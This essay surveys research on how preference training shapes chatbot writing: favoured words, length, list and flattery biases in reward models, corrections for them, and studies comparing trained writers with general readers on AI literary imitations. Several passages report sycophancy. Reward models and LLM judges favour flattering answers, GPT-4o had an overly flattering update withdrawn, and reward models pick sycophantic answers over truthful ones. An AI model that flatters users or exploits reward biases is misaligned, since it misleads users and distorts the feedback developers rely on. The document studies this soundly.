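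The researchers then tested whether raters prefer the words that the model favours. They had the post-trained Llama write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They removed every version that contained one of 21 notorious words, including "delve", because readers had already turned against them. The experiment therefore did not test how raters respond to "delve" itself. From the remaining versions, the researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the favoured words. They recruited most participants from African countries and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South.

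After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained, about half of the maximum. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. This is significantly different from 50% in a simple test that treats every rating as independent. But the ratings aren't independent, because each participant rated up to 20 pairs and about 135 people rated each pair. Juzek and Ward's second analysis allows for this, but it reports a significant difference from zero, not from 50%. Its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

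The result for "nuanced" also goes against the explanation. This adjective had the largest increase after post-training, but in pairs where it appeared in the version with more favoured words, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Participants may have recognised "nuanced" as typical of AI writing, as Juzek and Ward suggest, while the people who rated answers for Llama may not have. The experiment didn't include a reward model, so nobody has shown that one would learn a preference this small.

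Claims about other verbal habits have even less support. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of chatbots' overuse of "not X but Y" sentences, says human feedback is probably the decisive cause. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares post-trained models with people rather than with the same models before post-training.

### If users want these traits

A model that gives long, tidy and agreeable answers is doing its job if people simply like them, but votes alone can't show whether they do. Suppose two people ask how to treat a burn and both choose the longer of two answers. One has read both and prefers it because it explains when to see a doctor. The other has skimmed them and assumes that more text means more thorough advice. If a developer replaced the useful part with padding, the careful reader would change their choice, but the skimmer might not.

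In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

People and reward models made different choices in only about 15% of pairs for lists, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across all five traits, having more of a trait correlated at +0.36 with being preferred by a strong reward model and at −0.12 with being preferred by people. People seem to really prefer lists, and reward models seem to have learned this correctly, at least for the short questions in the test. Jargon and vagueness look like cues that reward models rely on but people don't want.

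The reward models tested chose flattering answers about as often as people did, or about 50% of the time. General-purpose models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose them about 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a general-purpose model could therefore get a more sycophantic model.

The test isolated length less well. In one published example, the longer answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and says that exercise lowers cortisol, a stress hormone, so it adds information as well as length.

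A majority of three quick judgements may reflect what Ghafouri and colleagues call constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot, rather than considered ones. Votes from ordinary users can be just as hard to interpret. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a site where the French government collects votes on chatbot answers, says that a liking for an answer's style is hard to separate from a genuine preference, and that the speed of a reply can also influence votes. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that current studies don't evaluate whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

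Training can also exaggerate a genuine preference, as in the example of the wedding summaries. In a sample of the data behind the four reward models, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, that becomes a preference of about 600 to 1 at the optimum, so the model would almost never write plain prose, even though people prefer it about a third of the time.

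### Correcting the reward

The most direct way to control length is to subtract points for it. Singhal and colleagues tried this reward:

adjusted reward = R + (1 − length/N) × σ

A length penalty can be added to the reward model's score, so that short answers get a bonus and answers over a maximum length lose points. The size of the adjustment scales with how much scores have recently varied. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty did not raise the reward. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the simulated raters preferred them to ordinary RLHF answers only 44% of the time.

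Balancing the comparisons by length worked much better on Stack. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under ordinary RLHF, and the simulated raters preferred them 57% of the time. But a correction can only help if the comparisons contain something besides length to learn. Balancing removed most of what the reward model could learn from WebGPT, and on RLCD the reward model's scores still followed length closely.

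Zhang, Xiong and colleagues adapted a method for reducing length bias to reduce formatting bias. They trained a reward model to give each answer a quality score and a format score, which together predicted the preferred answer. Training encouraged the format score to correlate with the amount of formatting and discouraged the quality score from doing so. Discarding the format score after training reduced the reward model's preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in its accuracy on a standard test. Deleting every pair of answers that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

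These methods work only for features that a program can count. For traits such as vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated trait is marked as worse. This lowered the disagreement between reward models and people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Lambert considers sycophancy harder to detect and correct than length or formatting. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange to each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers, and then had the Claude 2 reward model score the conversation. Answers picked by these scores were less sycophantic than answers picked by the ordinary scores.

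The researchers also estimated how much sycophancy would fall with a judge that always favoured the truth. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and compared the answer the reward model picked with the one this ideal judge would pick. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, while the ideal judge would have done so about 25% of the time. In roughly half of these cases, then, the model had written a truthful answer but the reward model picked a sycophantic one.

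## How trained writers and general readers judge the same text

InstructGPT's raters judged stories and emails but were not required to have any training in writing. How much this matters depends on how much trained and untrained people differ when they judge the same text.

Trained writers and general readers seem to differ moderately in how they judge ordinary essays. In *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings*, Crossley, Kim and colleagues (2025) had experts score 400 essays for overall quality with a rubric, while crowd raters compared the essays in pairs. The researchers considered 92% of the crowd ratings reliable enough to use, and raters' choices matched the crowd's overall ranking 67.9% of the time.

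The crowd was more consistent with itself than with the experts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.40. If both follow a normal distribution, experts and crowd would rank a random pair of essays the same way about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Crossley and colleagues still emphasise the similarities, partly because much the same linguistic features predicted both sets of scores. But those features explained only 30 to 35% of the variation in either set, so the groups could still differ considerably in what they valued. The experts and the crowd also used different methods, which probably lowered the correlation. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often contradicted their own scores when they switched to comparisons.

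With literary prose, trained and general readers have disagreed about something more basic, namely whether a person or a chatbot wrote the better passage.

### Fifty authors, imitated by people and by models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied whether language models can imitate literary authors well enough to compete with them, a question that matters in copyright lawsuits. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFA programmes), such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop.

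Each writer imitated authors from a list of 50, which included Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. For each author, the writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what should happen in the new passage. The summary came from a real passage by that author. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, making 150 human passages.

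The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and collected one passage per author from each model. They paired every human passage with an AI passage based on the same summary.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a chosen set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to write the original passages from the summaries, leaving out the passage that people and models would later have to imitate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one new passage, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human imitations of that author, making 90 pairs.

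The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, although none judged their own work. The 516 general readers came from Prolific, and all had college degrees and were born in Britain or the United States. Three trained readers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair without knowing where either passage came from. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In the other, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation that was closer to it in voice and style. They had to explain every choice in two or three sentences.

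### What the readers chose

The figures show how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

When the models had only the prompt, trained readers clearly preferred the human passages for both style and quality. General readers saw no difference in style and preferred the AI passages for quality.

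Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look much stronger. The ratio for trained readers judging style after fine-tuning is 8.16, which could easily be taken to mean that they chose the AI passage eight times as often as the human one. They actually chose it about 2.9 times as often. Each judgement enters the analysis as two rows, one for each passage, and the analysis compares the AI passage's odds of winning with the human passage's odds. If the AI passage wins a share p of the votes, then

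odds ratio = (p / (1 − p)) / ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))²

The reported ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 means odds of 2.86 to 1, or 74% of the votes. For the quality of prompted text, the reported ratios of 0.13 and 1.82 mean about 27% and 57% of the votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but these readers chose the human passages about two and a half to three times as often as the AI passages.

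Trained readers also judged the three prompted models differently. They preferred the writing of GPT-4o and Gemini to a human passage 19% of the time, but preferred Claude's 43% of the time. Claude's figure comes from 150 votes and has a margin of error from 33% to 54%. That range includes 50%, so these readers may have had no real preference between Claude and the human writers.

Training in writing may not explain all of the gap between the two groups, because they differed in other ways too. Trained readers earned $7.50 for each quality comparison, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded anybody who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but that would catch only extreme skimming. Reading two 400-word passages in that time means reading 1,600 words a minute, more than six times the normal rate. The researchers also excluded people who seemed to have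 used a language model to write their explanations. Some of the remaining general readers may still have read less carefully than the trained readers did.

The trained readers were also the people who wrote the human passages. They may have liked those passages partly because they had learned to write in similar ways, in the same kind of programmes. Literary critics or editors could have chosen differently.

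Chakrabarty and colleagues think that trained readers were reacting to signs of AI writing, especially clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first half of the experiment, trained readers tended to avoid passages with high detection scores, while general readers did not. This is limited evidence because human passages nearly always scored close to 0 and prompted AI passages close to 1. The score therefore mostly separates human writing from AI writing, and the table already shows that trained readers preferred the human writing. The researchers also had a language model list the clichés in the passages and two people check the list. The density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices.

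### After training on an author's books

Fine-tuning raised the AI passages' share of quality votes from 27% to 58% among trained readers. Their share rose less among general readers, so the gap between the groups shrank from 30 percentage points to 12.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment, with 131 general readers, found no significant difference between the two groups after fine-tuning. The difference became significant after the researchers expanded the group of general readers to 516, well beyond the planned 120. The evidence for a remaining gap in quality is strong (p < 0.0001). The result for style (p = 0.021) deserves some caution because the researchers had already analysed a smaller sample.

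The fine-tuned half of the experiment used only 30 AI passages, one for each author. The published margins of error account for differences between readers, but not for the chance that a model wrote an unusually good or bad passage. Still, the result doesn't depend on a few lucky passages. On quality, the AI passage won more than half the votes for 28 of the 30 authors, and its share ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed. On style, it won more than half for 29 of them. The exception was the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, for whom the AI passage won only 18% of the style votes. Seven eighths of the votes came from general readers, however, so these counts are weak evidence of which authors the trained readers thought the models had imitated well.

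The researchers also ran the fine-tuned passages through GPT-4o to correct errors and awkward phrasing, because fine-tuned models sometimes write ungrammatical or inconsistent text. They generated a new passage when one left out required content or copied the author's books word for word. At least one of the human passages had a misspelt word when readers saw it. Small corrections are unlikely to explain a jump of 31 percentage points among trained readers, but they could matter more for the final result, because 58% isn't far from an even split.

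The reversal shows that GPT-4o can produce a better literary style than its usual one after a fairly small amount of extra training. The model for Tulathimutte was fine-tuned on two books, and across the 30 authors, the researchers found no relation between the amount of training text and readers' preferences. The fine-tuning used only demonstrations, without preference comparisons or a reward model.

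Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's safe, polite default style to its post-training. Their results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't test a version of GPT-4o from before post-training. Training on the books may have removed habits that raters had encouraged, or taught the model more about an author than 20 sample passages could.

The experiment also leaves out much of what good fiction requires, such as inventing a plot or keeping a character consistent over 300 pages. Both the writers and the models worked from a summary of somebody else's scene, and the readers judged about a page at a time.

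### What a mixed pool of readers would teach a model

Developers often combine votes from people with different backgrounds, so the result can depend on who makes up the pool. If general readers make up a share g of the pool, and everyone votes on the prompted passages as these readers did, then

share of votes for the AI passage = 0.574g + 0.267(1 − g)

This passes one half when g is about 0.76. The pool prefers human writing if the share of general readers is below that threshold, and AI writing if it is above. The threshold is uncertain because the experiment included only 28 trained readers. It could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.85 if both groups' true rates were at the ends of their margins of error. It also varies widely between models.

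| Model | Trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Share of general readers needed for AI to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% | 99% |
| All three | 27% | 57% | 76% |

The experiment had 19 general readers for every three trained ones, so general readers cast 86% of the votes on prompted text. If the researchers had added up all the quality votes, the AI passages would have won 53% of them, and the total would have hidden the trained readers' strong preference for human writing.

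These numbers don't apply directly to preference training, where raters usually compare two model answers rather than a model's writing with a novelist's. A reward model would learn the general readers' taste only if the features they liked also differed between the models' answers. That seems likely for a feature like clarity, because some answers are clearer than others.

General readers agreed with one another much less than trained readers did about the quality of prompted text, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41. Agreement that low looks like random error, so developers might expect votes like those of the general readers to do little harm.

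Readers can share a preference even when their measured agreement is low. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from how often each verdict occurs, so agreement that comes from a general lean towards AI text is counted as chance. Suppose each general reader independently had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage in any pair. Two readers would then agree on 0.57² + 0.43², or about 51%, of pairs. That equals the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be zero. Yet if 101 of these readers voted on a pair, the AI passage would win more than 90% of the time.

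Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less, because readers' tastes vary. These tastes can vary from passage to passage and still lean slightly in the same direction overall.

Trained readers' votes seem to carry more information about individual passages. After fine-tuning, their kappa for quality rose to 0.67, while general readers' was still only 0.12. Trained readers' overall result was much closer to an even split, but they mostly agreed on which AI passages were better than the human ones and which were worse. A developer who wants a reward model to tell good passages from bad ones, and not just learn an overall preference for AI or human writing, would therefore probably learn more from a trained reader's vote than from a general reader's. This does not show that the developer should follow trained readers' taste.

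### The reasons readers gave

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the earlier analysis with 131 general readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the explanations readers wrote for their choices. The analysis uses the same passages and the same 28 trained readers, so its results don't count as independent confirmation.

Its figures also look different because they count pairs instead of individual votes. The human passage won 82.7% of the prompted pairs on quality by majority vote of three trained readers. In the larger analysis, human passages won about 73% of these readers' individual votes. Taking a majority makes a preference look stronger, because a two-to-one decision counts the same as a unanimous one.

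General readers most often praised writing that flowed well, was organised, or was easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful but usually didn't say why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average compared with 79, and quoted the text more often. They wrote about the narrator's point of view, a character's inner life, and particular images and sentences. They often criticised passages for repeating themselves or for explaining what the reader could already see.

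For example, in a scene from the instructions for imitating Tulathimutte, a man called Kant emails his friends, family and colleagues to tell them he is gay, and feels oddly let down when they take it well. The prompted GPT-4o compared the email's possible subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version. One said GPT-4o's overdone imagery was hard to stomach and its ending explained exactly what had already happened.

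The fine-tuned model's version was full of internet slang and long, anxious sentences. All three trained readers preferred it to the same human passage. They liked its narrative voice, which one of them thought made Kant easier to understand as a person. But one general reader had to read it twice and preferred the human passage for its simple language.

In this case, the preference for clear writing counted against the AI. General readers may have liked easy prose rather than AI prose in particular. Chatbots usually produce easy prose unless someone has trained them to write like Tulathimutte.

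The two groups sometimes preferred the same passage. In a pair of passages based on the novelist Marilynne Robinson, the fine-tuned model wrote about how longing for a berry makes it taste sweeter. A general reader chose this passage for its beautiful imagery, and a trained reader for its rhythm.

The wording of the question may have encouraged general readers to talk about flow. Both groups were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and the instructions defined coherence as "how well ideas flow together". A general reader who praised a passage as fluent and coherent was following the instructions. Trained readers saw the same wording but already had other ways of talking about prose. General readers might have given different reasons, and perhaps made different choices, if they had been asked which passage was more original or memorable.

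Trained readers may also have sometimes used the same shortcut. Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of them after telling them which passages were AI-written. One said they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another was horrified because they had expected to recognise AI writing. Before the interviews, the researchers had sent each writer 15 comparisons that the AI had won, ten of them against the writer's own work. Because the writers were reacting to these losses, the interviews can't show how often trained readers doubted their judgement overall.

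### Other comparisons of expert and general readers

In some earlier studies of AI fiction, readers liked AI stories as much as human ones or more, while in others, critics strongly preferred the human stories. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that these results differed because the readers wanted different things. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers.

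| Texts | Readers | What readers judged |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses | 68 business students | Creativity, readability, relevance, understandability, attractiveness |
| 1,056 stories | 10 Mechanical Turk workers | Fluency, coherence and overall quality, among others |
| 65 short stories | 10 literature students | Ten qualities |
| 48 short stories | 7 critics and writers | 14 yes-or-no questions about creativity |
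| 180 film synopses | 6 critics | Originality, narrative voice and attractiveness, among others |

The researchers measured 17 features of each text with software. Some were simple, such as average sentence length and the variety of the vocabulary. Others estimated how closely a story's themes were connected, how much its emotions changed, or how predictable its wording was to a small language model. They started from the idea that readers' liking for a text, U, is a weighted sum of its features:

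U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is the amount of one feature in the text, and each w is how much the reader cares about that feature. For each reader, the researchers trained a program on pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently, to predict the preferred text from the differences in their features. A method that can capture complex combinations of features predicted the choices better than one based on a weighted sum. A single list of weights describes a reader only roughly, because the same reader may like a long sentence in one story and find it tiresome in another.

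The researchers then grouped readers by the features that best predicted their choices and found two groups. The first, mostly non-experts, responded mainly to readability and richness of language. The second, mostly experts, responded more to the development of themes, the variety of rhetoric and changes in emotion over the story.

This broadly matches the reasons that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, but the experts and general readers in Marco and colleagues' comparison had mostly judged different texts and answered different questions. The business students rated readability directly, while the six critics rated originality and narrative voice, so their profiles might differ because of what they were asked. Only 13 of the 101 readers were professional critics or writers, and more than two thirds came from a single study of film synopses. The measure of importance shows that a feature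 helped to predict a reader's choices, but not whether the reader wanted more or less of it.

The human writers also differed between the earlier studies. Two of the studies in which experts preferred human texts compared the AI with professional authors, while the study of business students compared it with average writers. Some of the apparent difference between expert and general readers may therefore come from the quality of the human writing they read.

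In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, general readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to poems by famous authors. Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, object that 90.4% of the participants rarely read poetry and that two thirds didn't know the poets they were given. They argue that a poem's meaning depends partly on what readers bring to it, so a preference among people with little experience of poetry may only reflect how easy the poems were to read. This is a good objection to using the study as evidence that the AI poems were better. But these readers did prefer them, and people who rarely read poetry can also be the ones who rate it for a chatbot's developer.

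Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues study microfiction, stories of up to 300 words that deliberately leave gaps for the reader to fill. Their examples help to explain why reading experience can change a judgement. In a one-sentence story by the Mexican writer Edmundo Valadés, crazy sirens howl around the city in search of Ulysses. A reader who knows the *Odyssey* will recognise the mythical creatures who tried to lure Ulysses to his death, but other readers may see only an odd sentence about ambulances and police cars, however carefully they read it.

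The paper's two experiments on microfiction were small and can't show how large this effect is. In the first, literary scholars judged stories by human authors, and the ratings seemed to rise with the author's experience. In the second, literary enthusiasts judged stories written by AI and slightly preferred GPT-3.5's to those of a fine-tuned version of GPT-2. Because the two groups read different stories, the experiments don't show how their judgments of the same text would have differed.

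All of these models are now old, and the three that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested date from 2024. The large gap between Claude and the other two suggests that trained readers' verdicts could change a lot from one model to another, so the study's figures of 27% and 57% may not apply to current chatbots.

In March 2026, *The New York Times* ran a blind quiz comparing passages by people and by AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took it and 54% preferred the AI writing, close to the 57% among the general readers in their own experiment. But people chose whether to take the quiz, and the overall figure doesn't separate trained writers from everyone else. If some quiz-takers were trained writers who preferred the human passages, as the 28 in the experiment did, the share of other readers who preferred AI would have been slightly above 54%.

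## Whose judgement of writing should count

Trained writers and general readers often prefer different passages, so a developer who collects votes on writing has to decide whose votes to use. The case for expert raters has three premises: some writing is better than other writing, trained readers are more reliable than other people at telling which is better, and developers should train models towards the writing those readers prefer.

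### The case for expert raters

It's easy to defend the weak claim that some texts are better than others. If a story accidentally changes its narrator's name halfway through, almost everyone would prefer the corrected version. Readers can disagree about whether they enjoy long, ornate sentences without either being mistaken, but a reader who loves them can still tell a good one from one whose metaphor makes no sense. Varied taste does rule out a single correct ranking of all texts from best to worst, yet a reward model produces such a ranking because it gives every answer a number. So even if experts are right about many pairs of texts, some of their votes will reflect only what they happen to like.

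In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers agreed with one another much more than general readers did, which gives some support to the claim that trained readers judge better. But people who attended the same kind of writing programme may agree because they learned the same conventions. Critics have long suspected literary prizes of rewarding one kind of writing. In 2011 the Caine Prize for African Writing went to a story about hungry children in a decaying city. According to Modern Ghana's *NoViolet Bulawayo wins the best of 25 years of the Caine Prize*, people asked whether the story's power came from its inventive narration or from a global appetite for African suffering. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) discusses the similar charge of being a "postcolonial formula".

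A developer could test whether a preference is only a convention of one school by asking trained readers from different traditions, such as a Nigerian novelist, an American poet and an editor of crime fiction, to judge the same anonymous passages. If they agree, that explanation is less likely. If they don't, the developer at least knows that it is choosing between tastes.

Even if experts judge writing better, most users aren't experts. General readers in the same experiment tended to prefer the prompted chatbots' prose, so a model trained to please novelists might give most people writing they like less. This objection is weaker when users can't judge the result. Someone who asks for help with a contract wants it to hold up in court, whether or not they enjoy reading it. The objection is also weaker when somebody else will read the text, as with a job application. But neither exception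 applies much to a bedtime story that a parent asks for and enjoys. The premise that expert judgement should count more is easier to defend if it covers only cases in which users would defer to an expert if asked.

### Three roles for a rater

Whose judgement should count also depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In one, raters extend the designer's judgement by answering as the designer would with enough time to read everything. The designer can overrule them whenever they disagree.

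Raters may give evidence about a fact, either about the world, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community, such as whether most people in it find a word offensive. In these cases, designers are irrational if they ignore raters who know more than they do.

Raters may instead have authority because they represent the public, which has a right to a say. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, much as a legislature does. This authority requires a random or representative group of raters and a company that has agreed to follow the group's decisions, so Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has it.

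Each role calls for different raters and a different response when they disagree:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgement | People who judge as the designer does | Compare their answers with the designer's | Treat it as error and take the majority |
| Evidence about the world | People who know the subject | See whether they agree with one another | Usually take the majority |
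| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Find a fair rule, perhaps a majority vote |

Developers can defeat their own purpose by mixing these roles. If a company recruits a representative sample of the public and then dismisses everyone who disagrees with its staff, the sample no longer represents the public. Coyne finds milder conflicts in published work. InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, yet they also treated raters as sources of evidence by asking candidates for the rating job which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but discussed hard cases with them on Slack,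 so the raters' judgements were not fully independent.

A rater given a vague instruction, such as to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", may not know whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the standards of their community. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters so often disagree. A company may also say that experts or the public made a decision when it kept most of the control, and so appear less responsible for any harm.

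A designer may reasonably prefer to follow someone else's standard, which supports using expert raters. For example, a company could decide that it wants its model to write fiction that published novelists admire. It should then choose raters for their skill in reading fiction, even if they disagree with its engineers. The company would be responsible for choosing to follow novelists, but it wouldn't have to prove that they are right about literature, any more than a magazine's owner has to prove that its editor is.

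### A legal memo, a condolence letter and a short story

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into separate questions and choosing raters for each. His examples include medication doses, offensive words in popular songs and whether a chatbot should sound excited. A longer piece of writing can raise several kinds of question at once.

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for a memo on whether her client can end a lease early. Whether the memo describes a court case correctly is a question of fact, so the raters should be lawyers who know that area of law. A majority vote among them will correct most individual mistakes. A majority vote among general readers won't help if most of them prefer an inaccurate memo because it sounds more confident.

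Lawyers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If the courts haven't settled a question and five lawyers split three to two, a good memo would tell the reader that the answer is uncertain. Recording only the majority's view could teach the model to sound sure about it. But for the memo's tone and length, a company building a tool for one law firm could simply have raters apply the firm's house style.

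Professional writers' judgement should count for less when the text is a condolence letter. A novelist might mark down "I'm so sorry for your loss" as a cliché, but a grieving person may want familiar words. "He's in a better place" can comfort or offend, depending on who receives it. Raters should therefore come from the communities that would receive such letters, and ideally include people who have been bereaved.

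Suppose 60% of the raters are secular and 40% are religious. If 30% of the secular raters and 80% of the religious ones like the line about a better place, the overall vote is a tie, even though each group has a clear preference. The model would do better to ask about the family's beliefs or leave the line out.

A chatbot drafting a condolence letter might write that the sender wept at the news, though the user never said so. Some people would call this ordinary ghostwriting and others would call it lying. Professional writers have no special knowledge that settles whether it is acceptable, and the answer also matters to people who receive the letters but never use the chatbot. A representative group of the public therefore has some claim to decide.

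The short story is the hardest case. A copy editor can give evidence about plain errors, such as a character whose eyes change colour. Beyond that, the rater's role depends on what literary quality is. If trained readers can detect quality, their votes are evidence about it, and a disagreement suggests that one of them has missed something. If a community sets the standard, the developer has to say which community, because readers of literary magazines and readers of romances may want quite different stories.

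If there is no such standard, Coyne would let the designer decide. He argues that companies have property rights in their models and a reputation to protect, so they can choose how their models sound. His argument is more convincing for a chatbot's everyday tone than for fiction, because a user who asks for a bleak story should get one even if the company prefers cheerful endings. The designer's taste is a reasonable default when the user hasn't asked for anything in particular.

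The developer must also decide what to do when good readers of fiction disagree. One novelist may want a story about a marriage to end in doubt, while another wants the couple to separate. If the developer pools their votes, the reward model may score a compromise highest, even though it was neither novelist's first choice. Keeping each novelist's votes separate would let the developer train the model towards one coherent taste, or offer users a choice of tastes.

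### Whether experts have a stable standard

Choosing an expert is less useful if the expert's standard keeps changing or nobody can describe it. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years of experience. They scored the proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and whether anyone needed the product.

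The researchers also gave the experts a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals. They then tried to get Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, to predict each expert's exact scores.

Before it saw any of an expert's scores, the model correctly predicted 34% of one expert's scores but only 2% of another's. Lin and colleagues tried several ways to adapt it, including showing it examples and training it further. With the best method for each expert, it correctly predicted between 23% and 46% of the scores. They conclude that the experts judged in very different ways. This evidence is indirect, because it measures how much each expert differed from the model rather than how much the experts differed from one another.

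One of the methods, called model editing, directly changes a small part of a model. The researchers first edited the model using a description of each expert's background, then added the criteria that the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 32% to 18%. When the researchers also added the experts' reasoning, the predictions for seven experts were still worse than with the background alone.

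Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, and so may have described reasons they came up with later. Another possibility is that a small model couldn't make good use of the descriptions.

The results for the separate qualities also suggest a problem with the model. Its average accuracy was 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better than 4% on a five- or ten-point scale, so the model probably scored innovativeness consistently too high or too low. Lin and colleagues think the harder qualities depend more on outside knowledge and personal values. This may partly explain the gap, but market size also depends on outside knowledge, and the model predicted it about as well as technical validity.

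The experts' own scores also varied over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers, but all three percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. These small changes fit an expert who has a fairly stable opinion but is slightly inconsistent in turning it into a number.

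The study had no group of non-experts, so it can't show whether experts are more or less consistent than other people. Its experts may also have known more about technology than about markets. Business proposals are very different from short stories, although both require judgements of originality that are hard to check. The result about stated criteria is probably the most useful for developers, because an expert's description of how they judge may be a poor substitute for a record of what they chose.

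### Prize juries and an AI detector

In 2026, two literary prizes went to stories that the AI detector Pangram later flagged as machine-written. The writers deny using AI, and the organisers of both prizes investigated and cleared them, but the accusations remain disputed.

Readers and judges for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, and finally five regional winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?*. At least seven people read each winning story, Farook (2026) reports in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* for the foundation that runs the prize. After the literary magazine *Granta* published the winners in May, the AI detector Pangram rated one of them as entirely AI-generated and flagged two others. The foundation interviewed the writers, examined drafts and notes, and said it was satisfied that they had not used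 AI. One of the flagged stories then won the overall prize. *Granta* ended its partnership with the foundation, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*.

The Caine Prize faced a similar accusation in October, when *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the only exception was an excerpt from another writer's poem. According to a statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, an independent forensic investigator analysed four drafts, representing up to 27 hours of work, and found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story.

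The evidence on each side has gaps. Drafts and timestamps can show that a document developed over time, but not where every sentence came from. An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge puts the false-alarm rate of the detector, Pangram, at 1 in 24,000. It also says Pangram flagged none of the Commonwealth winners from the 13 years before 2025 and none of the 25 earlier Caine winners. If the Commonwealth prize had five winners a year, that makes 90 stories without a false alarm. This is a good record, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as about 3%.

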